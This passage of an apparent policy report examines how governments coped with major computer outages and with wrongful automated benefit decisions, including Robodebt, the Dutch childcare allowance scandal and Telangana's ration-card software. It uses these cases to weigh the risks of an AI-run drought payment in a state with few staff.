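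In Krishna district, Andhra Pradesh, the compulsory Aadhaar check has a usable override. When the fingerprint check fails, a village revenue officer can approve the transaction. In a survey conducted in 2018 and 2019, 2 percent of beneficiaries said they had missed a ration because of a technical failure, and the researchers found that officials quickly resolved most of these cases. Seventy percent of ration customers thought the new system was better than the old one. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so other places may do less well. The override also depends on a salaried official in or near each village who knows the residents. In the drought district, the nearest equivalent is the clerk who registers births.

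## What happens when a government's computer systems go down?

The clerk who registers births in the drought district could probably keep doing so if every computer in the capital stopped. Ukraine's registrars went back to paper registry books in December 2024, according to Komersant's *Ukrainian notaries fully resume work after Russian cyberattack*, after a cyberattack that Ukraine blames on Russia knocked most of the state registers offline. More than 1,400 couples married in the first week, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers disrupts marriage registration, real estate deals*. Most property sales in the country stopped during the same weeks because nobody could legally transfer a building without the property register.

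Outages like this are the best available evidence on what would happen if an AI service stopped. The systems that failed were databases, portals and file stores rather than AI models, but in either case citizens lose access to the service and officials have to work out what to do without the system. Five large outages since 2023 differed considerably in how long they lasted and what staff could do in the meantime.

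| Outage | Cause | Services lost | Backups | Recovery | Work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, July 2023 | Attackers flooded the eCitizen portal with traffic | More than 5,000 online services | Not needed, since officials reported no harm to data | About 4 days | Border officers issued visas on arrival |
| Indonesia, June 2024 | Ransomware in a national data centre | Services of more than 280 agencies | None for 98 percent of the data | Immigration within days, but data recovery only beginning after three weeks | Most agencies had lost the data they worked from |
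| Ukraine, December 2024 | Cyberattack | Most state registers | Copies of every register from the day before | 11 days for the first registers, 32 for the last critical ones | Registrars recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, but property sales stopped |
| South Korea, September 2025 | Battery fire in a data centre | 709 systems | Standby servers for 28 systems, remote copies for 352 | 95 days for all systems | Staff took applications in person and by phone and fax, and allocated organs by hand |
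| Romania, July 2026 | Cyberattack on the land registry | Property registration nationwide | Offline copies in several places | About 4 weeks | Notaries could not certify sales |

### Ninety-five days in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, workers at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon were moving 384 lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to reduce the risk of fire. A battery sparked, and the fire burned for 22 hours. Firefighters had to use water sparingly because the batteries stood about 60 centimetres from the servers (The Korea Times, *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents*, 2025). State auditors later found that the contractor had passed the work to unlicensed firms, which took no safety measures, and that the centre had turned down a fire inspection (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center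 fire*, 2026).

The fire destroyed 96 systems and took hundreds more offline. It also disrupted private companies. Banks could not open accounts by phone because they relied on government systems to verify identity, as The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* (2025) reports. Officials first thought normal service might take up to two weeks to return, but the interior ministry did not restore the last systems until 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

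While the systems were down, officials did a lot of work by hand. At a community centre in Seoul on the first working day after the fire, an official checked a screen and wrote on sticky notes which services were still unavailable. Welfare applicants had to come in person, telephone or send a fax. The welfare ministry drew up procedures that included providing some services first and settling the accounts later (The Asia Business Daily, *'Bokjiro' System Under Inspection After Restoration*). Other agencies extended deadlines and backdated decisions where necessary, The Asia Business Daily reports. At the border, immigration officers typed in visitors' addresses themselves (Korea's Ministry of Justice, *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational*, 2025).

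While the system that matches donated organs to patients was down, the welfare ministry had organs allocated manually, with the most urgent cases first. The disease control agency turned its public hotline into a reporting line for the most dangerous infections, and within a day it had set up forms on a commercial website for most of the others. Local health centres reported 3,913 cases through the forms before the official system came back a month later. After the centres entered their official records, that system showed 4,098 cases for the same period, so the improvised count was within 5 percent of the official one. The health centres already knew what to report and to whom, and the commercial internet still worked.

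Most welfare benefits had gone out the day before the fire, so the ministry did not expect a payment crisis, although it warned of delays to new applications, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Organ Transplant Management System Down, Emergency Allocations Handled Manually*. Within three days it was testing its main welfare systems before reopening them. South Korea therefore never had to pay a month's benefits by hand, so its experience does not show whether it could have.

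Britain's benefits department also kept paying pensions and benefits as normal during a cyberattack in November 2026, though it took a range of services offline after detecting the attack, according to Pylas (2026) in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Some online services were still disrupted on 30 November, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK DWP Cyberattack Disrupts Pension and Benefits Portals*. Regular payments are probably the easiest part of a benefits system to protect, since most of them repeat an earlier decision, while a new claim needs a person or a system to make a new one.

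### What staff could not do on paper

Paper worked best where officials only had to record something new. A registrar marrying a couple needs only the couple, the book and the authority to sign it. A notary handling the sale of a flat has to check that the seller owns it and that no bank has a claim on it, then record the new owner in a register that everyone else will consult. Ukraine had notaries throughout the outage, but without the register, people could not buy, sell or take out a long lease on property, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*.

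Romania had the same problem in July 2026, when an attack disabled the national land registry. Officials could not register new transactions or process existing requests, The Record reports. *Cyberattack in Eastern Europe* quotes a notary, Ana Stan, who could no longer issue a land registry extract, certify a sale or register a mortgage. Notaries still had the skills to do this work, but they had lost access to the only legally valid version of the land register.

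Health care falls somewhere in between. In February 2024 Romanian officials cut off internet access at more than 100 hospitals to stop an attack from spreading, and doctors and nurses went back to paper records, according to Business Today (2026). In Costa Rica, a criminal group attacked the finance ministry and other parts of the government in 2022. Another group, Hive, then broke into the systems of the fund that runs public health care, which had to shut down its critical systems, including the national digital medical record, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. The attack also hit the prescription system for public pharmacies, a local security consultant told KrebsOnSecurity (2022), and medical centres turned to paper forms.

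Doctors can record symptoms on a paper form, but the form doesn't contain the patient's earlier test results. According to CPO Magazine, one resident of the capital found a health centre working entirely on paper and unable to fill prescriptions, and some appointments were delayed by at least several days. The clinics stayed open but offered a reduced service.

Some documents are hard to produce by hand. In February 2026 Senegal temporarily closed the office that issues its identity cards and passports after a ransomware attack, according to ThaiCERT's *Senegal Temporarily Closes National ID Office Following Ransomware Attack* (2026). The office still had its staff, but officials cannot make biometric identity cards by hand. South Korea's community centres also had trouble with identity cards.

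Kenya got round a similar obstacle by relaxing a rule. When attackers brought down eCitizen, the portal for most government online services, travellers could not get electronic visas. The foreign ministry advised airlines to let them board without one (allAfrica) and said they would receive a visa on arrival, Semafor reports. This manual workaround needed a ministry with the authority to suspend the normal procedure and an officer at each point of entry. Kenyans who had trouble buying prepaid electricity through M-Pesa during the attack had no such officer to turn to. The portal was working again by 27 July, four days after it went down, according to allAfrica.

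### Backups, engineers and an apology from the hackers

Human offices kept some services going during these outages, but they did not restore the systems. Recovery depended mainly on whether someone had stored a copy of the data where the fire or the attacker could not reach it.

Ukraine had copies of every register with data up to 18 December, the day before the attack, its prime minister told parliament (Interfax-Ukraine's *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two*). By 30 December, the justice ministry had restored three registers that notaries use (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*). The property register resumed on 20 January, although notaries and registrars could not use it immediately. The justice minister said that no data had been lost, but staff still had to enter the paper records into the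 restored databases.

Romania's land registry agency insisted that its data was safe. But the security company KELA and other researchers reported that the attacker had deleted the database after failing to extort money, and that offline copies helped the agency recover it (bne IntelliNews' *Cyberattack cripples Romania's land registry, freezing property market before VAT deadline*). The government announced a staged restart on 11 August, according to press reports listed by Rescana, a security vendor. If KELA's account is right, Romania would have lost its register of who owns which land without the offline copies.

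In June 2024 attackers encrypted the data in a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, and demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. Backups had been optional for agencies, according to TechRadar's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers*, and 98 percent of the affected data had none. Analysts told The Jakarta Post (2024) that the government would have to collect that data again. But immigration services were working again within days, according to ABC News' *Indonesia says a cyberattack has compromised its data center*.

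The technology ministry had salvaged only 2 percent of the data when the attackers unexpectedly apologised and released the key for free. The ministry said the key worked, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Indonesia's Biggest Cyber-Attack Prompts Data Center Audit*. By mid-July it was beginning to recover the rest, according to Dissent's *Indonesia says it has begun recovering data after major ransomware attack* (2024). The agencies had offices and staff throughout, but the staff could not have reconstructed 98 percent of the data from memory, so much of the recovery depended on the attackers' decision to release the key.

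South Korea's backups were better than Indonesia's but worse than Ukraine's. Only 28 of the 647 systems in the first official count had a standby server that could take over at once, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did (The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*). Another 19 had a live copy of their data, which takes longer to bring into use. The Daejeon centre was sending backups of 352 systems to another site. The government had planned for its centres in Daejeon and Gongju to back each other up, but budget problems reportedly delayed the work (The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment*).

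The worst loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files. It had no backup because it was a large, slow system. The fire wiped out 858 terabytes belonging to some 125,000 users, as The Asia Business Daily reports in *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. An official believed that final reports had survived in the separate system departments use to approve them. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most, because it had told staff to keep all documents only on G-Drive. It began recovering what it could from personal computers, emails and printed records, according to a newspaper report reposted by skybrian-links.

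Recovery also took people, mostly engineers rather than clerks. South Korea brought in specialists from two research institutes and as many server-cleaning companies as it could find, to remove dust from the machines. Romania's land registry agency had to rebuild its whole network. Ukraine's security service worked on the registers during a war. Few low-income countries could assemble such teams quickly, although they could pay foreign companies to help.

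Officials' early estimates were too optimistic. Ukraine's first deputy justice minister expected full restoration within two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks, Justice Ministry says* (2024), but it took more than a month. In South Korea, officials first estimated two weeks, and restoration took more than thirteen. Most services returned well before the last ones, so these totals overstate the disruption to an average citizen. But a ministry with only enough cash and staff to last the official estimate would have run out of both before full restoration.

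After the fire, the South Korean government, one of the most digitally advanced in the world, found that it had been slow to restore some important systems. Han (2026) reports in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* that it regraded 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives rather than their number of users. According to Han (2026) in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, it plans to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 and to close the Daejeon centre in 2030. The 2028 date is more than two years after the fire, although the government had wanted this protection before the fire. Parliament approved 343.4 billion won, more than $200 million, for improving disaster recovery and moving out of Daejeon.

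### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia came close to a national outage in 2017 and handled it well. Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to public services, sign documents and vote online. The chip holds a secret number, the private key, which only the card can use to sign. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

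In August 2017, researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that ID cards issued since late 2014 might be vulnerable to attack. A successful attacker could impersonate the cardholder and sign in their name, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. RIA and its partners wrote a software update that replaced the faulty keys without replacing the card, and on 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which blocked their use online. A month later, about 330,000 people had updated their cards, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

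Several things made this manageable. The cards remained valid as physical identity and travel documents. Estonia also had Mobile-ID, which works through a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw, so the government could recommend it as soon as it announced the problem (ERR News (2017)). People could update their cards from home or at a government office, though so many chose the office that police stations filled up (GovInsider's *Estonia's digital ID shutdown brings security to the spotlight*). RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw (RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*). Estonia was also lucky to have about two months between the warning and the suspension, which officials in Daejeon did not have before the fire.

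One lesson from the episode was that Estonia should depend less on a single digital identity platform and encourage alternatives, according to Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017). That is sensible, but alternatives can fail together. At midnight on 1 January 2026, Estonians had trouble signing with the identity card, Mobile-ID and a third method, Smart-ID, all at once. Ambulance crews could not sign their records digitally and used pen and paper, according to RIA's *January in cyberspace* (2026). The three methods presumably shared some component, which would make this a common-mode failure. Paper was an easy substitute for the crews because an ambulance record, like a marriage record, contains new information.

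Estonia has also prepared for losing its data centres altogether. It keeps copies of important state databases on servers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's, so people call it a data embassy. These copies would survive a fire in Tallinn or an invasion of Estonia. The data embassy would not have helped with the flawed cards, because the problem was their keys, and a government cannot use even a perfect copy of the population register to check whether the person logging in is an impostor.

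### A state with no paper and no former clerks

Each of these governments had paper records, people who had worked with them, or both, so any conclusion about a state with neither is an inference. A short outage would probably do little harm. If the drought payment stopped for four days, as eCitizen did, most families could wait.

A longer outage would affect families differently depending on whether the system had already approved them. For approved families, the ministry would only need to repeat last month's payment, much as regular benefits in Britain kept going out. If the list of recipients had gone down with the AI system, the mobile money company would still have a partial copy in its own payment records. The ministry could ask the company to repeat those payments, if the two had agreed on this in advance and the money was available. This would not work if the same cause had also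 taken down the phone network.

New claims would be much harder. The district's clerk could write them down, as Ukraine's registrars wrote down marriages, given a printed form, a rule that a claim counts from the day it is entered, and perhaps a few hours' training. But while a registrar's job is finished once the book is signed, somebody would still have to decide each claim after the clerk had recorded it.

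Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system fails halfway through the season, after approving 5,000 of the 7,500 claims it would normally approve. Repeating payments would cover those 5,000 families. The other 2,500 would have to wait for their paper forms to be processed, and if that took as long as it did in South Korea, the worst of the drought could be over before they were paid. The ministry could instead pay everyone who applied from the hardest-hit villages and check the claims afterwards, much as South Korea's welfare ministry planned to provide some services first and settle up later. South Korea had officials and restored records to settle up with, but the drought district would have to hire the officials, and it would probably never recover much of the money it had paid by mistake.

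Losing the data for good would be worse for this state than for any of the others. South Korea's personnel ministry could at least search its computers and filing cabinets, and Indonesia's agencies had staff who knew what had been lost. This state would have no older records to search, so its ministry would have to send people from village to village to ask every family to apply again. Frequent backups, with at least one copy offline, would be worth more to it than to a state with offices, and they cost far less than a payroll.

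Backups would not be enough without engineers who could restore them, and a ministry with forty staff would probably have to find those engineers abroad while its systems were down. If a foreign supplier ran the model, a copy of the ministry's own data would not bring the model back. Giving the clerk a monthly printed list of recipients would make the ministry less dependent on outside engineers and suppliers, but anyone who saw the list would know which families had just received money, so the clerk would need somewhere safe to keep it.

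## Who notices when an automated decision is wrong?

When the Daejeon fire stopped the South Korean government's computers, the failure was obvious. Wrong decisions by a working system are harder to notice. If the drought payment system wrongly refused 500 families in a season, the ministry would see them as ordinary refusals among thousands. A mother who was refused would know that her crop had failed, but not whether the system had made a mistake or the rules excluded her.

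Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the Indian state of Telangana each made errors like this for years before correcting them. None used anything like today's AI models. Australia relied on a simple formula. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose whom to check, and officials did the rest by hand. Telangana, which came closest to an AI-mediated service, used machine learning to judge whether two records described the same person. All three also had benefits staff, accessible courts and interested journalists, which the drought district lacks.

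### Australia averages a year's income

Australia's Department of Human Services began piloting the scheme popularly known as Robodebt in April 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records the department used showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The department therefore spread the income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

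Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The department averages this to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and it sends her a debt notice. The annual total is correct, but the department wrongly assumes she earned it evenly, which is least likely to be true of people who need welfare for part of a year.

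The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). It had issued A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

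Many recipients of the notices could see that something was wrong, and by the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy. Appeals went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that debts calculated by averaging were unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives totals that a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later compiled. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114 it accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

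The tribunal had therefore found the error within about two years, but it heard these appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had appealed, the cases would have moved to a second tier whose rulings were public. The department didn't appeal, and it went on using averaging for everyone else. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

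Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the following year he published an article attacking the scheme. The article and another tribunal decision prompted the Department of Social Services to consult a law firm, which advised in an August 2018 draft that the averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, as a Federal Court challenge was succeeding. It later settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

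### The Netherlands reclaims the whole year

The Dutch government has paid parents an allowance for childcare since 2005. The tax office paid it in advance and often checked claims afterward, sometimes as much as five years later. After the media revealed in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had fraudulently claimed other benefits, the office began to check more claims before paying. A risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications selected which claims officials should examine. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using this indicator was discriminatory.

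Much of the damage came after the model's selection. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, officials could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, although the family had already spent the money on childcare. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they faced larger demands. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare agency they suspected, on a working assumption, unsupported by any figures, that 80 percent of the parents were in the wrong.

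The law had no hardship clause, and the cabinet had turned down a recommendation to include one. The argument against it was in effect that the benefits office should "operate like a machine", because exceptions would get in the way. Human staff can behave much like a badly designed algorithm if the rules leave them no room for judgement. The inquiry did not cover the risk model, so its findings don't show how much of the harm began there.

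Warnings began in 2009, when the government's legal adviser said that the tax office could reclaim only part of the allowance, but the office chose to reclaim it all. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules, and that December parents began writing to the minister. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on the treatment of 232 families. Ministers believed this was an isolated case that the tax office had already dealt with.

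In 2019 journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions, and in June the responsible state secretary accepted that the case against those parents had been too weak. In October the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned its earlier support for reclaiming everything. The tax office had chosen the strict option about ten years earlier. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

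### Telangana confuses two men named Syed

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, decides whether families qualify for the same subsidised grain that Jharkhand's ration shops distribute. It searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family breaks the eligibility rules, such as owning a car or a shop. A person's name and address often differ between databases, so the software has to judge whether similar entries refer to the same person. If it matches an applicant with somebody who owns a car, it marks the family as ineligible.

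The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how software matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, his widow, Bismillah Bee of Hyderabad, traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then refused her because they said her family earned too much, which the reporters found to be untrue.

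Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but the reporters found that officials often sided with it. Having to justify an override, and possibly answer for it later, probably discouraged many of them.

Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards. The software can't account for all of these, since the state only began piloting it in the food programme in 2016, and many cards may have belonged to ineligible families. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case in 2021, in what the Supreme Court called a "cryptic order". In April 2022 the Supreme Court told the state to check every cancelled card in the field (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, Supreme Court of India, 2022). The judges objected that the state should have checked the cards before cancelling them (Chowdhury,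 *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, 2022).

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a fresh check, processed 205,734, and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The government had earlier said that the software assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of those. If the remaining applications were approved at the same rate, about 37,000 households in total would get their cards back. The error rate for all the cancelled cards could be higher or lower, because families who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, and some eligible families may not have known they could.

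The court's order helped these households but did not remove the software. In January 2024, Telangana was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), and Bismillah Bee was still waiting for hers.

### Why correction took so long

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | Samagra Vedika |
|---|---|---|---|
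| Source of the error | Income averaged over fortnights | Full repayment for small mistakes, after a risk model or group check picked out the parents | Records of different people matched |
| Known harm | Unlawful debts for more than 400,000 people | 43,753 parents recognised as victims | 15,471 cards wrongly refused or cancelled among 205,734 applications checked |
| Early warnings | Tribunal cases from 2016 | Legal advice in 2009, officials' concerns in 2013 | Families' complaints and repeat applications |
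| What forced a change | Federal Court case | Ombudsman, journalists, parliament and a court's change of mind | Supreme Court order for field checks |
| Time from first use to correction | About four and a half years | About ten years | About six years, and only in part |

In each case, people outside the benefits office knew something was wrong long before the government corrected it. The errors were missing mainly from the government's own statistics. A woman who has never owned a car can tell without an audit that the automated decision is wrong. She needs an official who will believe her and has the power to reverse it, and someone who will then ask how many other people have had the same problem.

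Most of the people who eventually noticed wrong decisions belonged to institutions much older than the software, such as courts, tribunals, an ombudsman, parliament and the press. This is a good argument against building an automated benefits system in a country where those institutions are weak. They do not need to be large. Carney was one tribunal member, and Masood was one petitioner with a small charity.

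But the same kinds of institution also caused the errors or let them continue. The Council of State upheld the Dutch demands for years, and the Telangana High Court dismissed the case that the Supreme Court later took up. The Australian royal commissioner found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. The ombudsman's office and the appeals tribunal did nothing to hinder the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Front-line staff did not reliably catch or stop errors either. Australian public servants raised concerns that their superiors ignored, and Dutch caseworkers treated parents as probable cheats.

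The commission's recommendations included that the government listen to front-line staff, publish tribunal rulings that affect welfare policy and consider a body to audit automated decisions (Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023)). The first two would help a new service as much as an old one. A poor state could require a search for similar cases after every successful appeal, which would have made Carney's first ruling much harder to ignore.

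It would still need people to carry out the search. Telangana processed more than 200,000 applications in about three months. In a ministry with forty staff, each person would have had to decide about eighty applications every working day, before anybody visited a household. Telangana's offices were still open when Masood told the reporters that people used to get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know".

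We also can't tell from these three cases how often governments find such errors, because we only know about the errors that somebody found. A country with few lawyers and reporters might have many wrong refusals without a scandal of this kind.

### How many refusals would an auditor need to check?

A government can look for wrong refusals without waiting for complaints by picking some refusals at random and investigating each one. Suppose 2 percent of refusals are wrong. Each randomly chosen refusal then has a 0.98 chance of being correct, so the chance that 100 of them are all correct is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. That gives auditors about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error. With 150 refusals, the chance rises to about 95 percent.

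The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the programme, so 150 would work almost as well for a million refusals as for ten thousand. Higher error rates take fewer checks to detect. If 7.5 percent of Telangana's cancellations were wrong, visits to 39 randomly chosen households would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. In 2020 the Dutch government checked a random sample of the 25,000 to 35,000 people it had labelled as malicious or grossly negligent, a label that barred them from affordable repayment plans. The check suggested that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the criteria in use that year, in some cases because officials had not properly recorded a reason. Judged by the same criteria, a sample of ten in 2013 would probably have revealed the problem.

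Finding one error is much easier than measuring the error rate. If 3 of 150 checked refusals are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 6 percent. Estimating a 2 percent error rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 checks.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors choose from a complete list of refusals, each equally likely to be chosen. Auditors who visit only a few villages to save on travel can miss many wrong refusals. Suppose a bad satellite image caused every wrong refusal, and all of them are in 2 percent of villages. An audit of 30 families in each of five villages still covers 150 families, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of reaching an affected village. A list of refusals also leaves out people who gave up before applying or whose calls never went through.

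Above all, auditors must be able to check the facts without relying on the system's own records. An Australian auditor who averaged the same tax data again would have confirmed every debt, and would have needed payslips or bank statements showing when people earned the money to find the errors. A Telangana auditor who looked up Syed Hyder Ali in the vehicle register would have found that he owned a car, and would have learned of the mistake only by checking who he was.

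Even an honest audit can come too late to establish who was wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the Dutch parents compensated in the benefits scandal had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC's sources said that the government had accepted parents' accounts of never receiving a warning letter, although records showed that the tax office had sent one. At €30,000 or more each, that would come to at least €600 million, far more than a few hundred careful checks would have cost a decade earlier. The responsible state secretary disputes the figure, and replies in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the records only show that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded, and that officials may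 have wronged the same parent in other ways. The state secretary has refused to reassess the cases, so the real number may never be known.

### Audits that nobody sees

Few governments in poorer countries do even this much, since most of those in the World Bank's survey had at best a basic way of evaluating their AI systems. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Both work for an organisation that carries out such audits and would benefit from more of them, but even if they missed a few, the total would still be low.

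Some audits stay secret, like the Australian tribunal's rulings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk of mistreatment or neglect. The auditors concluded that in practice it mostly detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. In other cases, auditors can't examine the system. Amnesty International couldn't get access to Telangana's Samagra Vedika for its own audit, and Telangana refused to give reporters the code, saying the company that built it held the rights. In Amnesty's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), its researcher David Nolan argues that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder for outsiders to investigate.

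Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main obstacle is money rather than skill, and want the development banks and charities that pay for AI in poorer countries to require independent evaluation. That seems sensible for a ministry of forty people, since the funder could pay the auditors and insist on publication. It would work less well when a government buys a service with its own money. A funder that has publicly championed a project also may not want to find out that it wrongly turns people away.

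An audit of the drought payment would be fairly cheap. An auditor visiting five refused families a day would need thirty working days to see 150, plus time to travel between districts. The auditor would have to arrive before the families ploughed up the ruined crop and be able to recognise a drought-damaged field. If the audit found three wrong refusals, the ministry could pay those families straight away. To find the other wrongly refused families, it would have to work out what the three had in common, then correct the system or send people back to the villages.

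## Does starting with AI keep a human institution from forming?

An auditor who can recognise a drought-damaged field has usually looked at many fields, most of them unremarkable. Offices produce such people as a by-product of routine work. A new clerk handles the easy claims first, takes the doubtful ones to a colleague, learns which decisions a superior overturned, and after some years becomes the colleague others ask. If an AI system handles the easy claims from the first day, the district has no job in which anyone could learn this way.

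Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the work, and never-skilling means never gaining it because the machine always did. South Africa's tax service risks deskilling, while the drought district risks never-skilling. In the district, nobody would learn to decide the hard claims that the AI refers to people, or to notice when it gets ordinary ones wrong. As long as the service seems to work, the government has little reason to hire anyone who might learn. Most of the evidence for this worry comes from factories and hospitals rather than government offices.

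### Bainbridge's control room

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Designers automated what they could and left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

Taking over from a machine requires more skill than routine operation, because operators do it only when something has gone wrong. But skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to understand how the process behaves, which Bainbridge thought people learn only by running it and seeing the results. The first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and later generations of operators could not be expected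 to have those skills. The drought district would begin with operators who had never done the work by hand.

Supervising the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting its decisions. Telangana's officials, who could overrule the ration software but often sided with it, were in a similar position.

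Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and it concerns processes that can go wrong in seconds. But a clerk can spend a day on a drought claim and call someone for advice. This time helps a clerk who is out of practice more than one who never learned the work and may not know what to ask.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A finance ministry would probably find this hard to accept. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

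### An office that exists on paper

A government could respond by appointing a supervisor in each district, with the power to overrule the AI and a written procedure for appeals. In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) explain why offices created in this way often achieve little. They call it isomorphic mimicry when organisations copy the appearance of capable ones without their abilities. Uganda's anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 in a rating that also found a larger gap between law and practice in Uganda than in any other country it covered. Foreign funders encourage such copying because they want results they can see quickly, and a new law is easier to see than a change in how officials behave.

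An AI service fits this description only in part, because if it pays the right families, it does its job, unlike an unenforced law. The imitation would be in the supervision. If a supervisor approves whatever the system recommends, a human only appears to control the service, but a visiting funder would find the post filled and the procedure followed.

Andrews and colleagues also warn against premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation more than it can yet manage, so that it loses even the ability it had. In Kenya and Pakistan, customs officials collected more on imports as the official tariff rose to about 60 percent. Higher rates brought in no more, because importers had so much to gain from evasion that the customs services could not withstand the pressure. The researchers compare building state capability to bridging a chasm by shooting a thread across, then using the thread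 to pull a string, the string to pull a rope, and the rope to pull a steel cable. Putting the full load on the string would wreck the effort.

On this view, AI could help a weak office by deciding the ordinary claims, which would reduce the staff's workload. But the staff would still have to handle suspected frauds, disputed boundaries, and complaints from neighbours who got different answers. A clerk in the drought district would face these cases in the first week, without the experience of thousands of simpler claims that staff in an established office bring to them.

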